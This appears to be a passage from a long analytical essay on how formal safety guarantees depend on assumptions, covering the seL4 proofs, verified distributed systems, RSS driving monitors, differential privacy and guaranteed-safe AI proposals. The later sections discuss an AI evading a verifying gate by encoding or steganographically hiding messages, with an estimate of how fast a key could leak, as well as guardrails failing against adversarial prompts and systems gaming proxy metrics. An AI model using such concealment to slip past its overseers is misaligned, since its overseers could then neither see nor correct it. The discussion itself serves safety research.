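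A published ε can still mislead, as Apple's two figures show. NIST's 2025 *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226) tells evaluators to check what the guarantee protects as well as the size of ε, since protecting one message is much weaker than protecting everything a person ever sends. Evaluators also have to check the software and who can see the raw data, because a proof about published statistics doesn't cover theft of the database.

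### The 2026 ban on noise

The Bureau had planned to reuse differential privacy or something close to it. For the 2030 census, its staff compared ten ways of protecting block populations and preferred adding noise with a formal guarantee. The committee agreed, according to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*.

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, overruled that decision. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans noise from all the Bureau's new statistical products. The Bureau must instead publish less detail, for instance by rounding or by merging small areas, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The Bureau interprets the ban as covering record swapping too, so it can't return to its 2010 method (*Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). The public had no chance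 to comment before the order took effect (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026).

Commerce argues that noise undermined confidence in the statistics. This argument has some merit, because readers can see that a table has no figures for their neighbourhood but cannot see which figures the noise has changed. However, they may lose a great deal of data if the Bureau cuts the noise. Abowd told NPR, in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting redistricting data unusable. The Bureau's leaders have said they will not discontinue any products.

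The ban also brings back an assumption about what an attacker knows. Abowd and colleagues had warned in 2022 that withholding figures is provably safe only against someone who knows nothing relevant beyond what the Bureau published. Suppose a table hides the counts for two small groups, but its other figures show that the groups have four members in total. Anyone who knows that the first group has one member can work out that the second has three.

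At a meeting of statisticians in August 2026, the Bureau's Michael Hawes called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, agrees and complains that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter. He is right that an ε of 19.61 does not follow from any theorem. But the Commerce Department has not stated an acceptable level of risk either, although it has ruled out one way of controlling the risk.

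The dispute may outlast the order, which a new administration could revoke before the 2030 count. America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued in 2025 to force new 2020 results. Judges ruled that it had sued too late, but it refiled the case, which still challenges another of the Bureau's statistical techniques. The Bureau plans to release trial data for 2030 in mid-2027 and take comments before making decisions in 2028. Users will again be able to test the figures against their own needs, but the Bureau has yet to explain how, without a privacy-loss budget, it will measure the remaining risk to the people counted.

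## How to find assumptions that are missing or no longer hold

A proof can fail in use because it depends on something nobody wrote down, or because an assumption that was true when engineers chose it has since become false. Software with machine-checked proofs is a good place to look for unwritten assumptions because its developers often publish the code, the proof and a list of the proof's assumptions, which outsiders can compare.

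### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers proved that its C code does what a formal specification requires, and for some processors they extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to apply:

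- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
- The developers found every condition needed for the kernel's own use of memory to behave normally.
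- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which a secret could leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, which the proof doesn't cover. They also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but they advise anyone who is worried to look at the other assumptions first.

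A list like this shows a reviewer where to look, but it can only include assumptions that someone has already thought of. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes a missing assumption in the verification of the seL4 kernel. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, the seL4 team finished a proof that the kernel could stop separated programs from passing information to each other. The team warned that the proof could miss a channel in a part of the processor that the kernel never reads, for example if someone carelessly moved the kernel to a new processor with extra registers. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor the proof already covered. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The kernel never used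 that state, so nobody had put it in the model. The team then began a proof about a more detailed model of the processor to find out whether anything else was missing.

### Sixteen bugs around verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such gaps in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, and its developers had proved that the servers coordinate correctly. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it. They built a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail, and when they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They found 16 bugs:

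| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had saved the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Coordination protocols | 0 | |

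The proofs evidently prevented protocol bugs, since the researchers searched specifically for them and found none. In four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 reports of protocol bugs in a single year. Most of the 16 bugs they found in the verified systems came from false assumptions about the environment, such as that the network delivers every message exactly once. Nine of the eleven bugs in the linking code could make a server crash or hang.

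The repeated-request bug was harder to see because IronFleet's program filtered out duplicates even though its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the filter off, and the altered program still passed verification. This suggests a general way to test for missing requirements, by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the behavior that was broken.

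AI agents can now do some of this auditing. For *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified software, researchers had agents try to prove that specifications were wrong, and confirmed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 projects they released. In one project, seven specifications failed because they lacked conditions on the inputs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and Codex found 30, and each found some that the other missed. The audit looks for specifications that the software violates, that nothing could satisfy, or that contradict one another. It would miss a specification like IronFleet's, which is true of the program but requires too little.

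Assumptions about an outside service need a different check, against the service's documentation and its actual behavior. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a payment program that could charge a customer part of the price and mark the order as paid. The researchers found in the payment provider's documentation that merchants could switch on partial approval. In test runs, the program recorded charges of $16.80 for orders of $21.80. The team reclassified another suspected fault after trying it in the provider's test environment, so the documentation alone would not have been enough.

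### Checking RSS by machine

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, verified part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for machines whose software makes decisions while they move. They proved that the safe distances prevent collisions between cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other in one lane, and that any shorter distance would allow a crash in the worst case. One of their model's starting conditions is that the rear car's guaranteed braking (b_min) is weaker than the front car's hardest braking (b_max), so a computer can catch the violation that Koopman and colleagues described. The proof doesn't cover sideways movement.

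Strauss and Mitsch also translated such models into Python programs for simulation. They proved that the translation adds no new behaviour if computer arithmetic is exact, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A crash in the simulation of an unproved model therefore reveals a flaw in the model itself. None of their tests refuted the RSS model they had proved. In their main example, the fault was in a controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long and hit the car in front. A monitor derived from the proved model raised an alarm early enough that braking would have prevented the crash.

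### One cycle of a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it operates. ModelPlex, the method behind the monitor in that test, derives the monitor from a proof. Engineers first prove that every step the model allows is safe. ModelPlex then reduces checking whether the model allows a given step to arithmetic on measurements taken before and after it. If the step passes, the proof covers what the car just did. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the monitor as sitting between the controller and the motors or brakes, where it can replace a command with a safe fallback.

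Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the formulas for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. In each cycle of T seconds, the car either accelerates at A or brakes at B, and slopes or wind may change its acceleration by up to d. A car travelling at speed v may accelerate for another cycle only if the gap to the obstacle is greater than

v·T + ½·(A + d)·T² + (v + (A + d)·T)²/(2·(B − d))

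The first two terms are the distance covered during the cycle, and the last is the distance needed to stop afterwards. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with T = 0.1 seconds and, in metres per second squared, A = 2, B = 6 and d = 1. It could cover 2.0 metres in the cycle and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, for a total of 43.2 metres. If the obstacle is 43 metres away and the controller commands acceleration, the monitor overrides it and the car brakes. Braking at once takes at most 40 metres, so the car is still safe.

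After the cycle, the monitor compares the car's movement with the model. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, give or take 1, should have reduced the speed to between 19.3 and 19.5 metres per second. If the measured speed is 19.8, the car is slowing at only 2 metres per second squared, perhaps because it is on ice. The monitor has detected the false assumption within a tenth of a second, but the car now needs 98 metres to stop and has only 41. If the car had tested its brakes 150 metres from the obstacle, it would still have had room to stop.

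*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor can discard a bad command before it has any physical effect, but can detect a mistake about the physics only after the car has moved. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the machine may do once its model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer describe a learning system that may take only actions proven safe while the model fits. When the model stops fitting, the system may take any action, because the proof no longer identifies the safe ones. A refined version rewards the system for returning to conditions that the model describes. This worked quickly in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

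### What a monitor cannot detect

A monitor derived from a model checks only the quantities in that model, so it would have missed the processor state that the seL4 team left out. Some assumptions are also hard to check before the guarantee depends on them. The RSS monitor can detect that the car ahead is braking harder than b_max only when that car makes an emergency stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some properties that engineers can verify in advance cannot be monitored in operation.

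The most serious gap is in perception. If the car's software fails to recognise a pedestrian, the monitor receives a report of an empty road and finds nothing wrong. Giving the monitor its own perception doesn't easily solve this. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, argues that a conventional monitor cannot be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and also prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. For example, a monitor might brake whenever a certain share of its laser readings come from something close. If that share is small, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road, but if it is large enough to ignore snow, the monitor may also ignore a motorcycle. Software that can tell the two apart is probably too complex to verify.

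Chow and colleagues propose giving the harder task, selecting laser readings that show a clear path, to the car's main software. The sensor digitally signs each reading, and the monitor only checks that the selected readings are genuine and cover the lane densely enough. This check works even if the main software is wrong, but it still depends on trustworthy sensors.

### A response time exceeded once in ten seconds

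Response time is an assumption about a machine, so measurement should settle it. Dehler and colleagues studied cars that send some of their computing to a remote server. In 500 simulation runs, they made an object appear in front of a car, timed the reaction, and used the 99th percentile as the response time in the RSS formula. This was 0.319 seconds when the car did its own computing and 0.450 seconds when it used the server.

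One control cycle in a hundred would exceed this limit, which at ten cycles a second means one every ten seconds on average. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle starts a tenth of a second later and is very likely to be on time.

That argument supports a longer response time than the one they chose. If the car has to wait for the next cycle, it may respond only after 0.419 seconds, and the safe distance should allow for that. In the earlier example at 30 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second added more than five metres to the safe distance. The argument also depends on late cycles not coming in groups. Two in a row would occur about every 17 minutes if late cycles were independent, but every 20 seconds if half of them were followed by another. Grouping is plausible, since Dehler and colleagues note that dense traffic slows the software down. A car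 is also likely to need its brakes in dense traffic.

There are also few data on late responses. Only about five of the 500 runs lie above the 99th percentile, so the true share of late responses could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The simulation also supplied detected objects directly, which left out the time that sensors and recognition software need. For a real car, the team used a response time of 0.789 seconds, including 0.3 seconds added to make critical situations easier to produce. Without that addition, the response time is 0.489 seconds, about 50% longer than the simulated figure.

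The percentile may be good enough for comparing ways of sharing computation, which was the study's purpose, but it is not the upper limit that the RSS proof requires. Fulton and Platzer argue against ignoring even a disturbance with a 5% probability, because it may still occur during a long drive. The car's software also cannot measure its own response time while driving, so no monitor could detect when the assumption fails.

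### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026 NIST announced that a mathematical proof supported continuously monitoring and updating AI systems instead of securing them once. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), concerns guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. NIST concluded that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

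The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If prompts can be any length, a policy forbids infinitely many of them. Only finitely many computer programs are n bits long or shorter, so these programs cannot print all the forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could prove, for a particular forbidden prompt, that no program of n bits or fewer prints it. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker confirmed such a proof, then print the prompt it was about. Storing n takes only about log₂(n) bits. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. It would print a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never prove such a statement, even though many are true.

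The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of a program, but a filter only has to decide whether a prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks the prompts in the proof. The theorem would apply even to a chatbot that refused everything, and no prompt could make that chatbot misbehave. So the theorem alone does not show that some prompt will always get through. Vassilev's better evidence is that language is ambiguous and that researchers keep finding new attacks.

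A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. It assumes the system has every algorithm that can output strings of that length. Because there are finitely many prompts, a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle, but nobody has the resources to test them all.

Vassilev counts monitoring among the guardrails, so the theorems also apply to a monitor and to every updated version of it. The recommendation to keep searching for attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to limit the damage therefore doesn't follow from the proof, but it is still sensible. It aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which is also how cryptographers choose the length of a key.

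### Who has to act on a breach

If a monitor brakes a car because an assumption was false and nobody records why, every other car still relies on that assumption. Under UL 4600, the safety-case standard for automated vehicles, developers define safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold is evidence against the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

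Such indicators can reveal a problem long before crash statistics do. Suppose a developer assumes that cars ahead brake harder than 8 metres per second squared less than once in 10,000 hours of driving. If a fleet drives 30,000 hours without encountering such braking, the developer can be about 95% confident that the assumption is right. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would reach that total in three days. Showing in the same way that the cars cause fewer than one fatal crash in a billion hours would take the same fleet about 800 years. The indicator also supplies the probability that an assumption fails, which was missing from the bound in the first section.

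The manufacturer has to do the recording, because only its cars have the data. But it should not be the only one to see the results, as Boeing apparently was with the ten-second pilot response. Other manufacturers need the counts too, since a driver who brakes harder than one company assumed may later be in front of another company's car. A regulator or a committee like IEEE's could collect them.

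Finding a missing or broken assumption doesn't give anyone the power to correct it. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the gap in IronFleet's specification, the developers replied that the property, as they understood it, did not include the missing guarantee, and they added a comment to the source code. That may be enough for a research prototype, but Fonseca and colleagues could not have demanded more. UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, so unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding, the developer decides whether a crossed threshold leads to a new value.

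A binding rule could name the threshold for suspending an assumed value, the body that can suspend it, and the value that applies in the meantime. For example, if cars ahead braked harder than 8 metres per second squared too often, a regulator could require every RSS car to assume 10, the figure in Germany's rules, until someone had examined the records.

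## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals leave to be chosen

Each guarantee described so far covers a narrow task, such as keeping a safe distance or encrypting a message. Researchers who propose guaranteed-safe AI want similar proofs for much more general systems. In the design Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, a verifier must approve an AI's output before it reaches the world. Someone has to choose far more assumptions for such a proof than for the RSS formula.

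### World model, specification and verifier

The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the robot arm in the first section, the world model includes the arm's half-second stopping time and the assumption that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. The specification is that a moving arm never touches anyone. The verifier would confirm that a gap of 0.8 metres is enough.

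| Component | Choices it needs | Who should make or check them, according to Dalrymple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How much detail to include, what people might do, how often the model may be wrong | Experts in the field audit the model, which AI may have helped to write |
| Safety specification | What counts as harm, how likely it may be, over what period | Society, "ideally" through collective deliberation |
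| Verifier | How strong a guarantee to demand, when the guarantee expires | Developers supply the proof, and other parties can check it |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A level 1 model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3 human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. People are the hardest part to model at any level. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model give a range of possible human actions, without probabilities, and that the verifier check safety for all of them. RSS already does this for the car ahead, which may brake at any rate up to b_max. A range is much easier to audit than a prediction, but someone has to choose its limits.

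Someone also has to estimate how often the model is wrong. If that probability is at most p at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − p)^n. Suppose a car's software makes ten decisions a second and its model is wrong at most once in a billion decisions. The car makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so this bound allows about one failure in 28,000 hours. To guarantee no more than one failure in a billion hours, the error rate would have to be below one in 36 trillion decisions, and a fleet would need to drive for about a billion hours to observe one error.

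Specifications run from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every situation. Some useful ones are simple, such as a requirement that nobody can log in without the right credentials. It is also possible to specify that a machine must refuse to make DNA for certain pathogens, once someone has listed the pathogens. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify, because it requires a model of what each reader might do with the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could use a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as user complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that stand-ins tend to fail when a capable system optimizes for them, because the system may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing the harm.

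Dalrymple and colleagues reserve the term "strong guarantee" for the top three of their eleven verifier levels, where a finite amount of computing gives a known upper limit on the probability of failure. Some weaker methods are certain to give the right answer only if they run forever, so somebody has to decide when to stop them and trust the result. They also suggest proofs that expire. An AI could operate for a fixed period and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier but leaves less time to prepare the next one.

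### Who should choose

Dalrymple and colleagues focus mainly on the technical problem and leave the procedure for collective deliberation open. They put the burden of proof on developers once an AI passes some threshold of risk or capability. They expect the developer to state every assumption, which can then be "challenged by the regulator (and society at large)". They say other safety-critical industries work this way, and that it would make democratic oversight of AI easier.

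Other industries have often fallen short of that description. The FAA apparently never saw Boeing's evidence of a ten-second pilot response, and people who live near American reactors cannot find out how many attackers the guards must be ready for. The Census Bureau published its privacy-loss budget, and hundreds of users could argue about it, but the Bureau's own committee made the decision. A written assumption gives people something to object to, which they lack when the assumptions are hidden in a neural network's training data, but no one is obliged to answer their objections.

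The timing of public input also matters. If the public sets an acceptable risk before the developer builds anything, the developer has to design for that number. If the developer instead proposes a number for others to challenge, the challenges come when the product is finished and its costs are sunk. Dalrymple and colleagues endorse both procedures without saying which takes precedence.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

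The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into building these components. Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024. The original plan was to create tools for writing world models and checking proofs, give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning, and demonstrate the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would let through only AI outputs it could verify. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

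AI improved faster than ARIA had planned for. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical demonstrations in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the demonstrations were based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had since proved false.

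Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director and published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The first of its two parts is an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The second applies such methods to real systems. The programme runs until the end of 2027. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code in Android devices.

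ARIA has also funded research on who should choose, setting aside £3.4 million, about 6% of the programme's budget. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for ways in which "diverse groups of stakeholders can collectively deliberate about safety specifications" and about acceptable risk thresholds. Two of the six teams that ARIA lists work directly on that problem. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads one, which studies how to combine people's conflicting views about risk using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Aviv Ovadya leads the other at the AI & Democracy Foundation. The remaining four work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify an AI without exposing private data.

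An example shows why Brill's subject matters. Suppose three groups have to agree on the highest acceptable chance of failure per year, and they want one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. If they take the middle value, the limit is one in a million. If they take the average, it is about one in 3,000, because the most tolerant group's figure is so much larger than the others. If every group can veto higher risks, the limit is one in a billion. The highest and lowest of these limits differ by a factor of more than 300,000 even though the groups' preferences stay the same, so someone also has to choose the rule.

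The results known so far are methods and plans. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* describes designing and coordinating deliberations to define formal safety specifications, but reports no specification or risk level that participants have agreed on. Ammann's plan still lists making these choices informed and legitimate as an open challenge. If the work succeeds, she writes, specifications will reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

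The move to cybersecurity may leave this research with less to do. Hardly anyone objects to a specification that one program must not read another's memory, whereas a controller for the electricity grid would have forced people to decide how many blackouts are acceptable and whose power goes off first. One of the earlier projects, on drug supply chains, came closer to that kind of choice. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its mathematical models. These interviews are a good source for a world model, since people in the industry know how shipments go wrong, but a weaker one for a specification, because the patients who would go without a drug may weigh a shortage differently.

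### An AI driver behind an RSS check

David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, offered driving as a concrete case where guaranteed-safe AI could work soon. A neural network that nobody can prove anything about could drive the car, while a small program, like the runtime monitors in the previous section, brakes whenever the network's next command would leave less than the safe RSS distance. The proof concerns only the small program and its assumptions, so the manufacturer can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

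Manheim would build this gate in layers. The bottom layer would be a verified operating-system kernel such as seL4. Engineers would then establish the sensors' failure rates through standard reliability testing, and the RSS rules would go on top. He claims only that the gate would confine the network to behaviour that meets the rules, not that the network itself would become a safe driver.

The next table sorts what the gate needs into world model and specification. It draws on the choices described in earlier sections.

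| What the gate needs | Where it belongs | Who has chosen it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The car's response time (ρ) | World model | The manufacturer can measure it; Intel's developers set one second |
| The car's highest acceleration before it responds (a) | World model | The manufacturer, which can enforce it in software |
| The car's weakest braking (b_min) | World model | The manufacturer tests it, but owners change tyres and roads freeze; Intel used a driving-school value of 4 m/s² |
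| Errors in measured gaps and speeds | World model | The manufacturer and its sensor supplier, by testing |
| Hardest braking by the car ahead (b_max) | Both | Intel's developers used 8 m/s², and German rules allow 10 |
| Sideways movement by neighbouring cars | Both | Intel's developers, who worked backwards from the width of a lane |
| A pedestrian's top speed | Both | Each developer, since IEEE 2846 requires a limit but gives no number |
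| What counts as failure: a crash that the car causes | Specification | Mobileye's researchers, who adapted it from tort law |
| How often a failure may happen | Specification | Mobileye's researchers assumed that the public would want about one fatal crash in a billion hours |

The entries marked "both" are difficult. b_max looks like a fact about cars, which would put it in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include all relevant effects and to be cautious where feasible. Intel's developers knew that modern cars can brake at 12 metres per second squared, so a cautious world model would use at least that. With the developers' other cautious values, the gap at 30 metres per second would grow from 111 to 130 metres, and a lane would carry about 800 cars an hour instead of 930.

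The value of 8 sets how hard the car ahead may brake before a collision stops being the automated car's fault. Because this is a decision about responsibility, it belongs in the specification, and by Dalrymple and colleagues' own standard the public should have a say in it. An engineer who puts the number in the world model instead leaves that decision to experts. Auditors should therefore check which numbers in the world model are below the physical maximum and ask who decided that the difference was acceptable.

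### The argument over "modulo assumptions"

Manheim originally gave his post an unqualified title and wrote that cars obeying the RSS rules would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, objected in the comments that this was plainly false, since a road may be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software may misread the layout of the street. He argued that the RSS rules model only a small part of driving and treat pedestrians cursorily, assuming that they also follow the rules. In his view, the proof holds in "an extremely simplified toy world", and the transfer from that world to real streets is exactly what supporters of provably safe AI need to show.

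Manheim replied that he had meant accidents the car causes, and corrected the sentence. He argued that no driver can rule out being hit, and that an AI able to prevent all harm around it would need the powers of a universal dictator. He also pointed out that the RSS paper deals with pedestrians. On a residential street, for instance, the car must be able to respond and brake while staying at least 50 centimetres away from them.

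Habryka was right about the original sentence, but the correction does not fully answer him. He added that a car could drive recklessly among pedestrians and still satisfy the proof if its assumptions about them were wrong. In the kerb calculation in the section on IEEE 2846, a car passing a waiting pedestrian at 50 km/h is driving carefully if people cross at no more than 1.8 metres per second, but is going more than four times too fast if they may cross at 4.0. Whether the car "causes" the crash therefore depends on who chose the assumed pedestrian speed. Another commenter raised the same difficulty about an icy road that the city should have salted, where several parties might be to blame.

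Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, accepted that Manheim was following standard safety engineering but doubted that it could be extended to perception. To act cautiously, a car has to detect when something is unlike anything in its training data, and Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that it will. Prediction has the same problem, because toddlers and kangaroos do not follow traffic rules and companies keep selling new kinds of scooter. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He also stressed that safety has to be maintained after a product goes on sale, and that budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat to it.

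Manheim agreed with the general claim but thought his narrower one still held. Code can be free of every known technical flaw even if a swindler can still trick someone into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved except for whatever the assumptions leave out, and measuring its progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the suggestion enough to rename the post.

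The new name is more accurate, but counting assumptions is a poor way to measure progress. A developer can shorten the list by replacing ten modest assumptions with a single sweeping one, such as the assumption that perception is always correct. A better measure would be the probability that at least one assumption fails in an hour of use, which was the dominant term in the bound in the first section.

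A commenter raised a third objection, expecting that any gate would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or let through actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that most of the RSS rules come down to limits on speed and distance, which a simple program can check. That answer is reasonable for a motorway, because the car has only a few controls, everyone agrees that a collision is bad, and braking is nearly always available.

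### The same table for an AI agent

Now suppose a company has an AI agent buy its supplies. The agent can browse the web, send email, run programs, edit the company's files and spend money. A gate checks every action before it takes effect. The next table lists choices the gate's designers would face, with the nearest equivalent for the car in brackets.

| Choice | Measured population? | Agreed worst case? | Competent chooser? |
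|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the company can cut the agent off (response time) | Yes, from timing tests | Yes | The company |
| What the agent has permission to do (the car's own acceleration) | Not needed, since software can enforce it | Yes | The company |
| What a sudden stop leaves behind (the car's own braking) | Only on the company's own systems | No | The company, in part |
| How people and other software respond (braking by the car ahead) | No | No | None |
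| What attackers plant in the pages the agent reads (no equivalent) | Only past attacks | No | Security specialists, in part |
| What the gate fails to notice in a message or program (sensor error) | Only known tricks | No | Very few people |
| What counts as harm (a crash the car causes) | Measurement can't settle it | No | Legislators and courts, where a law applies |
| How often harm may happen (fatal crashes per hour) | No accident record | No | A public body, if one took on the task |

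The company can fill in the first two rows as well as a carmaker could. The third is harder because the agent has nothing that works as reliably as brakes. If the gate halts the agent halfway through moving a customer database, the half-moved database may be worse than either the old or the new one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents built on language models, describes a benchmark of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the overall outcome safe.

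The fourth row has no good entry in any column. Researchers can film thousands of drivers, and friction limits how hard any of them can brake, but nothing comparable limits what a person might do after reading an email. The population also includes other companies' AI agents, which behave differently after every update, and people may change how they behave once they know they are dealing with a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar problem for cars, since drivers may become more aggressive around automated vehicles as they get used to them. The gate would have to block nearly every email if the world model allowed for every possible response. To avoid that, somebody would have to decide which responses to ignore, without recordings to consult.

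Commenters under Manheim's post discussed what the gate could overlook. One pointed out that an AI could hide a forbidden answer by writing it in a code the gate cannot interpret. Manheim replied that the gate could reject anything unintelligible. Others then raised steganography, the hiding of a message inside harmless-looking text. Dalrymple was already working on this problem and described ways to limit how much information an AI could secretly convey through its choice among equally good answers. He thought that "maybe 2 bits per day is okay".

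A leak of two bits a day would be negligible for many purposes, but at that rate an AI that knew a 128-bit encryption key could leak all of it in 64 days. Whether the limit is acceptable depends on what the AI knows and how long it runs, and no regulator or standards body has a procedure for setting one. Another commenter doubted that such a strict limit was practical and thought a proof might only rule out leaks of around a gigabyte.

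For the last row, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should set the acceptable failure rate, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set one for high-risk AI. Aviation could base its target of one failure per billion hours on a long process of expert agreement. The paper points out that AI in emergency response or clinical triage has no such agreement and no accident record from which to derive a standard, so public deliberation would have to create one.

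Even a willing public body would struggle to find advisers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants thought meaningful estimates need people who know both the risk in question, such as biological weapons or hacking, and how AI is developing. They considered such people extremely rare. Professional forecasters could partly stand in for them. Some participants wanted to test whether language models could simulate the missing experts, but others worried that nobody had validated this.

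Manheim acknowledges most of this. He limits his argument to tasks with a clear definition of responsible behaviour, and thinks some rules for AI could follow existing law, for example a ban on materially helping someone carry out a biological attack. A gate could enforce such a rule cautiously by refusing many harmless requests. For the risk that an AI acts on its own against its developers' wishes, he says people would first have to work out what "safe" means. The driving example therefore shows that a gate can work where law and long experience have already settled most of the choices in the table, but it gives little reason to expect the same for the purchasing agent.

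### Can a cautious world model be good enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson raises a more basic objection. He compares the approach to the models engineers use to calculate how much load a bridge can bear, but argues that its supporters expect much stronger results. He says any proof will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, will need detailed data about the world's initial state, and will probably hold only for short periods. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had verified properties of its onboard software but had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

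Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written before she became director of the Safeguarded AI programme, concedes that the guarantees are about a model. She replies that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Such a model needs less data about starting conditions and can leave out detail that does not affect the result. She cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained entirely in simulation. Its designers could not easily model the soft rubber on the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat some human players.

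Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero, and says that rough estimates would be a much more reasonable aim. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. She is right, since Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows probabilistic limits and the safety engineers in earlier sections use them routinely.

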